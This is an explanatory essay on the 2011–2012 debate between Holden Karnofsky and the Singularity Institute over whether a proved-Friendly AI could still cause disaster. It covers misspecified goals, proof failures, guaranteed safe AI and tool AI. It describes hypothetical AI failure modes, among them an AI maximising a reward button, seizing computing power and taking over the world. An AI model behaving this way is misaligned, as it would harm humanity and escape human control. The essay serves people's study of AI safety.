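# The argument that a flawed attempt at Friendly AI could raise AI risk

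## What the Singularity Institute planned to build, 2000 to 2011

The Singularity Institute (SI) was a small American non-profit founded in 2000 to speed up the development of artificial intelligence (AI). It later focused on making advanced AI safe, as its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky grew concerned about the risks. It appears as SIAI in early documents and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. SI hoped to learn how to build a machine far more intelligent than people, with goals that were "Friendly", in SI's term, and to prove that they were before anyone switched the machine on. Holden Karnofsky (2012), co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that this plan was far more dangerous than the standard way of developing software. He wrote that if SI's work affected the risk of human extinction at all, it would increase that risk,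 though he thought it much more likely that the work would have no effect.

### Goals and the intelligence explosion

Karnofsky used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. Many writers use the term more loosely, for a machine that roughly matches people across most tasks, but the 2012 dispute concerns AGI in Karnofsky's stronger sense.

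SI expected such a machine to have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The machine predicts what each available action might lead to and takes the action with the highest expected score. The expected score of an action a is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over every outcome o, where P(o | a) is the probability of o given a, and U(o) is the score of o. The formula doesn't require feelings or malice. But anything U leaves out has no weight in the sum, so the machine will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in expected score.

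The word "Friendly" came from Yudkowsky, who was also SI's chief theorist. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and that act to benefit people and not harm them. He meant outward behaviour, and he did not assume that the way to produce it was to copy the human instinct for friendship. An Unfriendly AI is an AGI with any other goals. In a late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky insisted that a mind stronger than all its rivals could still be Friendly if it did not kill people or order them about.

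The AI's goals were so important because of the "intelligence explosion", an idea that SI took from the statistician I. J. Good. As Yudkowsky (2010) retold it, Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2001 that an AI might pass the human level and keep improving very quickly, because it could add hardware and rewrite itself, and because transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. Designers therefore could not rely on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing something false. They should also assume that nobody could restrain it by force, so safety would depend on its goals.

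Hanson doubted that any one project could pull so far ahead of the rest of the world in this way. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. The team produced working hypertext and gave a famous demonstration in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to a dominant position. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how much each improvement helps produce the next, which was enough for the human brain but too little for Engelbart's team. Karnofsky was also sceptical of a sudden jump to AGI, but his central objection to Friendly AI does not depend on that. He assumes for the sake of argument that SI has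 its superintelligent machine and considers what would happen next.

### The argument in six steps

Karnofsky set out SI's reasoning as he understood it:

1. There is some chance that someone will create an AGI in the next 20 to 100 years.
2. The AGI will probably have a utility function and will seek to maximise it.
3. It will be so much more intelligent than humans that it can reshape the world to that end, and humans will be unable to stop it.
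4. It is therefore crucial that its utility function be reasonably in harmony with what humans want. A Friendly AGI would change the world for the better by human standards. An Unfriendly one would in effect wipe out humanity, or do worse.
5. Unless designers take great care to make the utility function Friendly, it will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible.
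6. It is therefore crucial to develop "Friendliness theory", which would help to ensure that the first powerful AGI is Friendly. Whoever develops the theory could build a Friendly AI with it, or could spread it so that other AGI builders are more likely to get their goals right.

This summary is a critic's, and it is more definite about timing than SI was. In MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web version of SI's general introduction to its work, the institute declined to forecast any particular time when such an AI would arrive. Some steps are also less secure than others. The claim that an AGI will act on a utility function is an assumption about design, and Karnofsky later attacked it with his proposal for "tool AI", software that works out the best plan and shows it to a person instead of carrying it out.

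The last step could mean building an AI or publishing theory for others to use, and SI kept both options open. In his notes on a February 2011 interview, Karnofsky (2011) recorded SI's staff as saying that their mission was ultimately to get Friendly AI built before Unfriendly AI. They were still laying the groundwork. SI was spending about $500,000 a year in total, and the staff thought that trying to build a Friendly AI, once they had the theory and the team, could cost several million dollars a year. SI had neither an AI nor a design for one in 2011, so Karnofsky was objecting to its plans.

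### Why a small error would be fatal

SI held that even goals that look sensible could be lethal if they left out one thing. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of an AI trained to make humans smile. Its utility function might end up scoring smiles but not the happiness behind them, in which case the AI could do best by covering the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to have users press a "reward button", which they do when it pleases them, might fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers representing reward.

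Those goals are crude, but Yudkowsky uses the example of boredom to argue that a longer list of human values could also fail. Designers might capture almost everything people care about but forget that people do not want to relive the same good moment again and again. Maximising could turn this small omission into a large error, because a powerful enough machine could find the single highest-scoring experience and repeat it for ever. Its utility function would give this future a perfect score, but most people would think it had lost nearly everything of value.

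Engineers ordinarily deal with such mistakes by trying again, but SI and its supporters thought that an intelligence explosion would make this impossible. Karnofsky discussed the "hard takeoff", a jump to superhuman AI too quick for people to react, with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major donor to SI (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn called all forms of it dangerous because they are one-way transitions, which nobody can correct midway or reverse. The designers would therefore have only one attempt, and, as in the boredom case, a near miss may be as bad as complete failure. Karnofsky accepted this reasoning for the sake of argument but used it against SI, asking why anyone should trust any team to make no errors if even small ones are fatal.

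SI hoped to soften the problem. In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed a stock horror story in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He answered that the story frightens us only because everyone who hears it already knows that this would be unfriendly. An AI with the same understanding would know it too, and might do the right thing even if its programmers had written down the wrong one. This addresses the worry about forgotten details, but it makes safety depend on the part of the AI that does the understanding, with no safeguard against an error there.

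### Extrapolated volition and the need for proof

Yudkowsky's fullest proposal for what the goal should be was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Designers would have the machine work out what humanity would want under better conditions ("our wish if we knew more, thought faster") and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. They would not write a moral theory into it. In his simplest illustration, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would follow his request without helping him.

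The AI was to do this extrapolating for the whole species, on moral questions that people have not yet thought to ask. If the answers were too scattered or contradictory, Yudkowsky wanted a young Friendly AI not to guess, but to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down. This would protect people when the AI detected its own confusion, but would do little if it extrapolated wrongly and found the result clear. Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as it was published, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which also lists the possibility that human values do not converge as one of the idea's main problems. Six years after the essay, Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, still presented the approach as a solution to the problem of what goals to give an AI.

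A self-improving AI would rewrite its own code many times, and each rewrite could change its goal, so starting with a good goal would not be enough. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites (0.999^1000). Testing each new version would not remove so small a risk, and the later versions would be too clever for their makers to test with much confidence. SI therefore wanted the AI to change itself only when it could prove that the change preserved its goal, which would keep errors from accumulating. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought this part of the work "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". By 2011 SI's staff were describing it to GiveWell as one of their main research questions: how to build something that keeps modifying its own source code while holding one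 overall goal constant.

SI expected to prove only what the AI would be trying to bring about, not how the world would turn out. A proof that the AI's goal never changes would not show that the goal was right to begin with. In 2004, Yudkowsky's list of comparatively easy ways to wipe out the human species included building an AI that improves itself with near-perfect reliability and keeps its goal fixed, when its programmers do not understand what that goal really amounts to. SI had therefore already described the danger that Karnofsky emphasized eight years later. Karnofsky and SI disagreed about whether a team could avoid the danger with enough care and theory.

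### How GiveWell came into it

GiveWell studies charities and publishes recommendations for donors. In its early years it concentrated on fields such as international aid, which made SI an odd candidate for review, but some GiveWell readers also followed SI's work and kept asking for an opinion of it. One of them, Paul Crowley, explained why in a comment on GiveWell's blog in August 2010. He suggested that for anyone who cares about total well-being, it is hard to see how even the best charity for people alive today could match one that reduces the risk of extinction by a relatively small amount.

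Crowley was responding to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short post of 29 June in which Karnofsky summed up his view. Karnofsky had already sketched his reasons in a comment. He wrote in the post that AI carried enormous risks and upsides that deserved serious discussion, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think SI was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. In the comments he explained that no idea he had heard for directly reducing such risks had convinced him that it would more than negligibly improve humanity's chances.

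He also worried about Pascal's Mugging. He said that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. But if someone told him a story with gigantic stakes and no serious evidence, he would not pay merely because he could not name a probability low enough to dismiss it. SI's staff told him in 2011 that they did not rely on that argument either.

Another reader in the same thread, Ian Turner, asked whether a charity that tried to reduce the risk of extinction might end up causing the end of life. Karnofsky did not address this there and kept to the question of whether such work helps. In the February 2011 interview he accepted much of SI's position, agreeing that Unfriendly AI was a threat to human existence and that a Friendly AI, if it came first, would be astronomically beneficial. However, he had doubts about SI's approach and its team. After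 the exchange with Tallinn, he concluded that they disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy and how people would be likely to use an AI (*GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, 2011).

GiveWell then opened a programme called GiveWell Labs, which could consider giving opportunities of any kind, and SI was no longer out of bounds. Karnofsky wrote up his reasons for still not recommending it on LessWrong, the discussion site where many of SI's supporters gathered. GiveWell as a whole stood behind the decision; the arguments, he noted, were his alone. The main documents of the dispute are these:

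- **February 2011:** GiveWell's interview with Jasen Murray and others at SI, from Karnofsky's notes.
- **May 2011:** the exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn, which began with a telephone call on 10 May and went on by email.
- **May 2012:** Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, with his estimate that even a carefully checked Friendly AI would have a greater than 90% chance of ending in disaster.
- **Summer 2012:** Yudkowsky's reply, which deals with tool AI.
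- **Summer 2012:** a longer, point-by-point reply by Luke Muehlhauser, SI's executive director, who had read Karnofsky's post in draft and conceded some of its criticisms of the organisation.

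## May 2012: why an AI with a checked proof of Friendliness could still be a disaster

In his first objection, Karnofsky supposes that SI has achieved almost everything it hoped for. In this scenario, SI has built a machine far more intelligent than any human and has a formal argument that the machine's utility function is Friendly. SI believes the argument is airtight and has had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it. SI then switches the machine on and lets it reshape the world. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be about as bad as one caused by an Unfriendly AI.

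The figure assumes that the machine exists and works. Karnofsky was not forecasting that SI would destroy the world, since he thought SI's theory would most likely turn out to be irrelevant. The figure also doesn't compare SI's plan with any other. At this point in the post, he had argued only that Friendliness theory could achieve "at best only a limited reduction" in the chance of a bad outcome. To claim that SI's work would make things worse, he needed a safer alternative, and he used tool AI.

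He admitted he had no tight argument for the number. He thought designing a Friendly utility function was probably beyond even the best human team, and he had a general intuition that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. But he also named several specific things that could still be wrong after the 100 checkers had finished, and these are easier to examine than the number.

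### Four ways to fail

A formal argument can lead to a good outcome only if four things are right: the proof, the specification it is about, the values the specification expresses, and the AI's picture of the world.

Published proofs sometimes contain mistakes that reviewers miss. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives an example from cryptography. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues introduced a new kind of digital signature, called OMS, and offered a proof that it was secure. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that an attacker could easily break it. The four-page proof of one theorem had contained an unnoticed error. A proof about an AI that rewrites its own code would presumably be much longer.

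A flawless proof is little use if it proves the wrong statement. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) describes a developer who had a formula that he believed captured the security of his operating system. The formula turned out to be a theorem of set theory that held for any function, so proving it would have established nothing about his system. A Friendly AI team could make a subtler mistake of the same kind. For example, if the designers wanted people to be free and their formula measured freedom by the number of options open to each person, a powerful AI might satisfy it by offering everyone a billion nearly identical breakfasts, without making anyone freer in the sense the designers meant.

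Karnofsky distinguished this from a case in which the formula exactly matches the designers' intentions but the intentions are catastrophic. Designers who wanted above all to end suffering might formalise that wish perfectly, and the AI might fulfil it by painlessly killing every creature that can suffer. Checkers who compared the formula with the intention would find no discrepancy, and recognising that the intention was bad would take moral philosophy. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was partly an attempt to avoid this problem. But CEV also needs a specification, which would have to give phrases like "if we knew more" a formal meaning.

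Finally, the AI's utility function might be safe but its model of the world wrong. Karnofsky said the flaw could lie in the AI's prior, meaning the probabilities it starts from before it sees any evidence, or in its way of matching observations to predictions. He worried about flaws that stay hidden until the AI has greatly changed its surroundings. For example, an AI trying to give people a comfortable climate might learn from a century of records that cloud cover varies smoothly with sea temperature. If it then cooled the sea well below anything in the records, the clouds might respond in a way that no earlier measurement could have revealed. A well-built AI would go slowly because it would know it was guessing outside its data, but an AI with a flaw in how it judges its own uncertainty would lack that caution.

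If the four failures were independent and equally likely, each would need a 44% chance of happening for the chance of at least one to reach 90% (1 − 0.56⁴). That is a high failure rate for something that 100 outstanding people have checked. At 10% each, the chance of at least one would be 34%, and it would be lower still if a team good enough to avoid one failure was also likely to avoid the others. Karnofsky didn't make this calculation, but he did say that there were probably further ways to fail that he hadn't thought of, and that by SI's own arguments even a small error in any of them would probably be catastrophic.

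### The analogy with cryptography

Karnofsky offered a comment by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often wrote on LessWrong, in place of a tight argument. Wei Dai feared that someone would show an AI design to be safe, and that either the proof or its formal definition of "safety" would then turn out to be wrong. He said this often happens with proofs of "security" in cryptography, even after decades of research into how to do them. He thought that proving an AI design Friendly would be harder, probably much harder, and that researchers would not have decades to practise. He recommended *Provable Security in the Real World* by Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011), a review which warns that protocols can be vulnerable to attacks that existing formal analyses do not cover.

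A security proof in cryptography is usually conditional. It shows that anyone who could break the scheme, in some stated sense, could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. Michael Rabin gave an early example in 1979 for his encryption scheme. The user picks two secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n. To encrypt a message m, the sender squares it, divides by n and sends the remainder. Decrypting means finding a square root in this arithmetic of remainders, which is easy for someone who knows p and q. Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages without knowing p and q could also factor n, which mathematicians believe is infeasible on ordinary computers if n is large enough.

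According to MIRI, Ron Rivest soon noticed that the whole system becomes much easier to break if an attacker can trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. For example, suppose n is 77, with secret factors 7 and 11. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the remainder after division by 77, which is 23. In this arithmetic, 23 has four square roots: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The user cannot tell which one the attacker started with and may well return 45. The attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, then finds the largest number that divides both 35 and 77, which is 7, one of the secret factors. If the user returns 10 or 67, the attacker learns nothing and tries again with another number.

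Rabin's proof was correct, but its definition of security covered an attacker who has only the public key and the encrypted message. Real attackers can sometimes also get a user to decrypt messages on request. The proof shows how to turn any method of decrypting messages into a method of factoring n, so an attacker can follow the same procedure using the user's decryptions.

SSH, a protocol for logging in securely to distant computers, has a longer history of this sort. Paterson and Watson's *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* describes an early analysis that proposed variants of SSH's packet format and proved them secure under a slightly extended version of the usual definition. Other researchers later published attacks on SSH, and Paterson and Watson then wrote a new formal analysis. Repairs also take time to spread. In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues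 report that the first of two internet scans in late 2015 and early 2016 found 130,980 servers still vulnerable to an attack published in 2009.

A reader asked Wei Dai why he had chosen cryptography for comparison, since proofs that ordinary algorithms are correct seem to fail less often. Dai guessed that this was because programmers can test an ordinary algorithm, so they seldom try to prove the correctness of one that doesn't work, and because correctness is easier to define formally than security. He thought Friendliness would be even harder than security to test and to define formally.

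Cryptographers face attackers who look for gaps on purpose. Even if a Friendly AI team faces no such attackers, the AI would do a similar search itself as it looked for the outcome that scores highest. If a gap in the specification allows a very high score, a powerful enough search will probably find it. The list of broken cryptographic schemes is therefore good reason to doubt that expert checking is enough. It does not justify a figure of 90%, because it doesn't show what share of all proved schemes eventually break, and many have held up.

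### Goertzel's complaint and Yudkowsky's defence of proof

Yudkowsky took up the 90% estimate near the end of his reply in the summer of 2012. He was glad that Karnofsky saw the problem as hard, but suspected that Karnofsky was attacking a common caricature of Friendly AI, in which programmers put all their effort into a carefully checked proof that turns out to be no more relevant than a proof that the computer's processor does arithmetic correctly. Yudkowsky associated the caricature with Ben Goertzel, though he wasn't sure that Goertzel had invented it.

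Goertzel, an AGI researcher, had once held the title of Director of Research at SI. In October 2010 he published an essay, also carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), against what he called SI's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof that it is safe will very likely end the human race. He doubted that such a proof was feasible. A proof applies to a real machine only if certain assumptions about physics hold, and physicists sometimes revise their theories. "Safety" and "Friendliness" are also vague everyday notions, and he thought it might be impossible to reduce them to the precise goal that a proof needs. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he considered closer to being provably Friendly than anything SI had made public, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He strongly suspected that any AGI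 efficient enough to build would be somewhat unpredictable.

Karnofsky and Goertzel both distrusted untested theory, but they disagreed about how dangerous mistakes would be. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, since they had changed and taken many forms over time, and he doubted that an AGI with roughly human values would quickly lose all respect for them. Karnofsky reached his 90% figure partly by accepting SI's view that small errors are fatal. If Goertzel was right, many of the errors on Karnofsky's list would be survivable, so the figure would drop and SI's case for proof would weaken.

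Yudkowsky wanted less than certainty from proof. In a 2005 comment, which MIRI later quoted, he granted that the axioms behind a proof might be inconsistent, but said that if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, whereas small chances of error would add up over ten thousand separate judgements. This matters for an AI that will rewrite itself many times. In 2012 he said that an AI whose self-modification was proved stable might work but would not be guaranteed safe, whereas with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed".

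MIRI took the same position in 2013 and admitted that both the specification and the proof could be wrong. It considered Friendliness much harder to specify than security, because the task takes a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. It did not expect to have to verify a whole AGI, and suggested that perhaps only the top layer of control could be formally verified. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people often misunderstood it. A reader later pointed out that Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008, so Goertzel had not invented the idea.

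Some cryptographers defend their own proofs in a similar way. *In defense of Provable Security* (2013) accepts the cryptographer Dan Bernstein's point that there is really no such thing as a "security proof", but warns that people who design cryptosystems the way they design software should expect a lot of broken ones. This is a reasonable case for proof as one safeguard among several. Yudkowsky's claim that an AI without proofs is certain to end in disaster is much stronger, and he supports it less well. His argument about accumulating errors applies to a machine that rewrites itself thousands of times without supervision. It is weaker if people make the changes and can look at the results of each one before making the next.

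Yudkowsky conceded more about the specification than Karnofsky had asked for. He said that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing. He added that if SI had been using mathematics to hide from uncertainty, a 90% chance of doom would be an understatement, because the vast majority of goals that look plausible at first glance and can be proved stable would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Karnofsky about a team that takes great care to choose the right theorem, and whose AI can notice some of its own errors, as CEV was meant to allow. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that such a team would fail. Human wishes have hidden complexity, Yudkowsky wrote, but it is finite and people can learn it. He pointed out that the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. He thought that specifying what people want involves deep and subtle traps, but that their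 number must be finite. If humanity had two hundred years to work on the problem and faced no penalty for guessing wrong, he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome".

The finiteness of the task is evidence against Karnofsky's suggestion that it may be beyond any human team, but much weaker evidence against the worry that a first attempt will miss something. One reader brought up Google's Chrome browser, which is also finite and which attackers had recently broken by chaining together 14 different bugs. SI also did not expect to have the conditions under which Yudkowsky would relax. It thought that other people might build an AGI first, which limits the time, and that a takeoff could not be reversed, which makes wrong guesses fatal. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky did not disagree much about how dangerous a single untested attempt would be.

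The question about knowledge is harder for Karnofsky to answer. If all 100 checkers were confident that the AI was safe, anyone who still expected disaster would need a reason to think they had all missed the flaw, and Karnofsky had offered only an intuition and an analogy. Nick Beckstead, commenting on Yudkowsky's reply, pointed out that the scenario could also mean that the checkers had found no error but were not confident that there was none. Karnofsky would then need no special knowledge, because he would share their doubts. Yudkowsky said he had read it that way all along, and Beckstead responded that this made Yudkowsky's question less compelling.

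Beckstead nevertheless thought 90% was too high for the evidence Karnofsky had cited. He found the figure more plausible if the team had only one chance to press the button and could not test any of the parts beforehand. That seems fair, because Karnofsky's reasons establish a serious chance of disaster but not one as high as 90%. Even a 10% chance would make the launch reckless when the disaster is extinction.

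### Machine-checked proofs and the SIKE attack

A wrong proof has become by far the easiest of Karnofsky's four failures to prevent. Proof checkers such as Coq and Lean use a small trusted program to check that every step of a proof follows from their axioms by fixed rules. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a Coq proof of the four colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The original 1976 proof had made some mathematicians uneasy because it relied on a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. An error like the one in the OMS paper would be unlikely to pass such a check. The remaining doubts concern the axioms and the checker itself, which is small enough for people to study closely.

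This would help the team in Karnofsky's scenario only a little. On the even split used earlier, a proof that was certain to be correct would lower the chance of disaster from 90% to about 82%, because the other three failures would be just as likely as before. Mathematicians had also agreed long before on what the four colour theorem says, so Coq had a definite statement to check, but nobody has a comparable statement of Friendliness.

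A case from cryptography is more relevant to the 100 checkers. SIKE was a scheme for agreeing on secret keys, designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Its designers submitted it in 2017 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was choosing new standards, and after years of public review it reached the fourth round in July 2022. Within weeks, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022), by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, described an attack that broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. The SIKE team accepted that the scheme was insecure and should not be used.

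Karnofsky and Wei Dai could reasonably cite this as an example of their point, since many capable people had looked for flaws and missed a serious one. But SIKE was only a candidate, so its designers could abandon it before it became a standard that people depended on, while SI's plan, as Karnofsky described it, had no such stage.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The modern proposal closest to SI's plan is "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out and defends these approaches. Its co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, given the world model,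 or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For an AI that does medical research, for example, the specification might limit how harmful the molecules it identifies could be.

This requires less than SI did. The AI can have any origin and remain a black box, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs are acceptable. The specification can also be narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0 (no specification) through level 3 (hand-written rules for a few limited properties) to level 7 (everything that humans might want in every context). SI's Friendly utility function belongs near the top of that scale. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep seeking a higher score. The maximiser that SI had in mind always has such a reason, which is much of why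 its small errors were so dangerous.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer the world model as their answer to the last of Karnofsky's four failures. SI's AI would carry its world model inside it, where a flaw could stay hidden. In the new scheme the model is separate, so people can audit it in advance and compare it with events while the AI is running. The model should also represent its own uncertainty, including "Knightian" uncertainty, to which nobody can attach a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how uncertainty weakens a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved the AI safe for n steps according to the model, then the AI should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in ten thousand, that is about 90% after a thousand steps but only 37% after ten thousand. Someone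 still has to know ε, and Karnofsky worried about errors that do not show until the AI has changed the world, which are the errors most likely to make an estimate of ε too low.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. For example, we might want a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also sometimes disagree about whether anyone has been harmed.

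Human behaviour is also hard to capture in the world model, because a model of people that was both accurate and easy to understand would itself amount to an AGI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model instead list a set of things each person might do, and that the verifier show the AI to be safe whichever of them happens. This avoids having to predict people, but the wider the set, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve.

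They also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, partly by arguing that an AI can carry out elaborate plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough to plan in. An AI powerful enough to be a serious danger would therefore be evidence that good models are possible. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the people doing the checking would have a good model. They add, correctly, that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This would apply to Karnofsky's preferred approach as well. He would presumably reply that some approaches let people discover a false assumption while they can still do something about it.

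Their comparison to bridges raises the same issue. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, they write, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Theory did make bridges safer, but engineers could also learn from the bridges that fell.

Dalrymple has tried to put some of this into practice through Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why Dalrymple changed course that November. Frontier models were improving faster than he had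 expected, so he saw less point in paying a dedicated team to train specialised models to use the programme's tools. He cancelled that part of the work and turned to a general toolkit for verification. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, which now send data over the internet that once went through dedicated wires.

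Nora Ammann has since taken over the programme, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a shift towards applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reported in May 2026 that £18 million meant for fine-tuning models had gone to the toolkit instead. She also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme, due to finish at the end of 2027, now aims mainly to make society more resilient, for instance by helping people build software that is much harder to attack. This is worthwhile, but it falls far short of a guarantee for a superintelligent machine.

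Ammann expects fleets of AI agents to produce formal proofs on a scale no human team could match. As they do, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will need to audit those most carefully. The programme is funding tools to help, such as software that searches for edge cases and hidden assumptions, and monitors that check whether new observations still fit the world model. She also raises a problem not on Karnofsky's list. Someone who receives a proof from another organisation needs good reason to believe that it is about the system actually in use. A regulator would need to be able to confirm this even when the developer wants to keep parts of the system secret.

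## 2011 to 2012: why trying could be worse than not trying

Karnofsky's doubts about proof imply that SI's plan is worse than no plan only if the default path, how people would develop AI without SI, is safer. An operation that kills nine patients in ten can still be worth attempting if all ten would die without it. Karnofsky had worked out his safer alternative, tool AI, a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn.

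### The bomb and the map

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the phone call that began Karnofsky and Tallinn's exchange. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He said this made him think like someone with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing is worse than trying a doubtful cure. He also compared SI's work to defusing a bomb, and thought the burden of proof was on anyone who said the work could not be useful.

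Amodei thought the bomb comparison assumed too much. He said SI's ideas of Friendly and Unfriendly AI were so vague that they most likely would not apply at all to what actually happened. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from the one SI had in mind, in which case the steps people associate with defusing it might set it off. In Karnofsky's milder version, the bomb is real, a group of people know nothing about bombs, and a bomb squad may or may not be on its way. He thought such people were probably not helping by thinking up suggestions for the squad and should put their energy elsewhere.

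Amodei was describing harm, whereas Karnofsky was describing wasted effort, and neither explained how the harm would come about. But in the same call Karnofsky asked why, if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, people wouldn't have it report the results instead of acting on them. That question later gave him an explanation of how the harm could happen.

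He explained the idea by email, using Google Maps. A driver enters a destination, and the software suggests a route and displays it. The driver can follow the route, ask for a different one or ignore it. Karnofsky sketched an AGI that would work in the same way, in a few lines of code that carry out these steps:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
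3. Score the predicted outcome, and remember the action if it beats the best score so far.
4. Report the winning action, with a display that lets the user explore its likely consequences.

The first three steps are much the same calculation that SI expected an agent to perform. Only the last step differs, because an agent would carry out the winning action. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do. He expected programmers to develop it by working out how humans make predictions, then running the same method on better hardware with more data. Computers had overtaken people at arithmetic this way, practically overnight, without rewriting their own code.

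Tallinn said the prediction function was the part that worried him. A function good enough to make the whole system an AGI would have to contain most of the AGI's abilities, so he called it a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. He asked what the system would do with a very hard question, such as whether a certain program will ever halt. Finding the answer might take enormous computing power, and a system that knew more physics than its makers might find harmful ways to get that power. Karnofsky replied that a prediction is only a calculation, in which the program combines a digital description of an action with the data and produces a result. He compared this to the way people can imagine doing something without doing it.

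Karnofsky's reply works for the program he wrote down, which has no instruction that could acquire more hardware. But it depends on programmers understanding prediction well enough to write the prediction function themselves. Engineers have since built powerful predictors by training neural networks whose inner workings they only partly understand. Tallinn's request for a guarantee is reasonable for predictors of that kind.

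Tallinn also worried that, even if the predictor had no hidden fault, someone could write a trivial "master" program to query the tool for the best action, carry it out and repeat. In his example, the program keeps querying the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but he didn't expect people to want it. He wrote that hooking Google Maps up to one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

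Tallinn asked whether competition would change that, since rival groups would be under pressure to spend less time waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it hardly mattered. He thought whoever first switched on such a tool could have it design superweapons and take control of the world within days, and so would have no reason to let it act without a human. Both men thought the tool would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. But Karnofsky argued that Friendliness theory wouldn't reduce this danger, because a greedy user would ignore it and a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people wouldn't need it.

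In June, Tallinn tried to express the disagreement as a probability. As he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be a tool like this one, that it would have no harmful side effects and that nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave the combination less than a 10% chance based only on its number of parts, and probably less than 1% once he considered the other evidence. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

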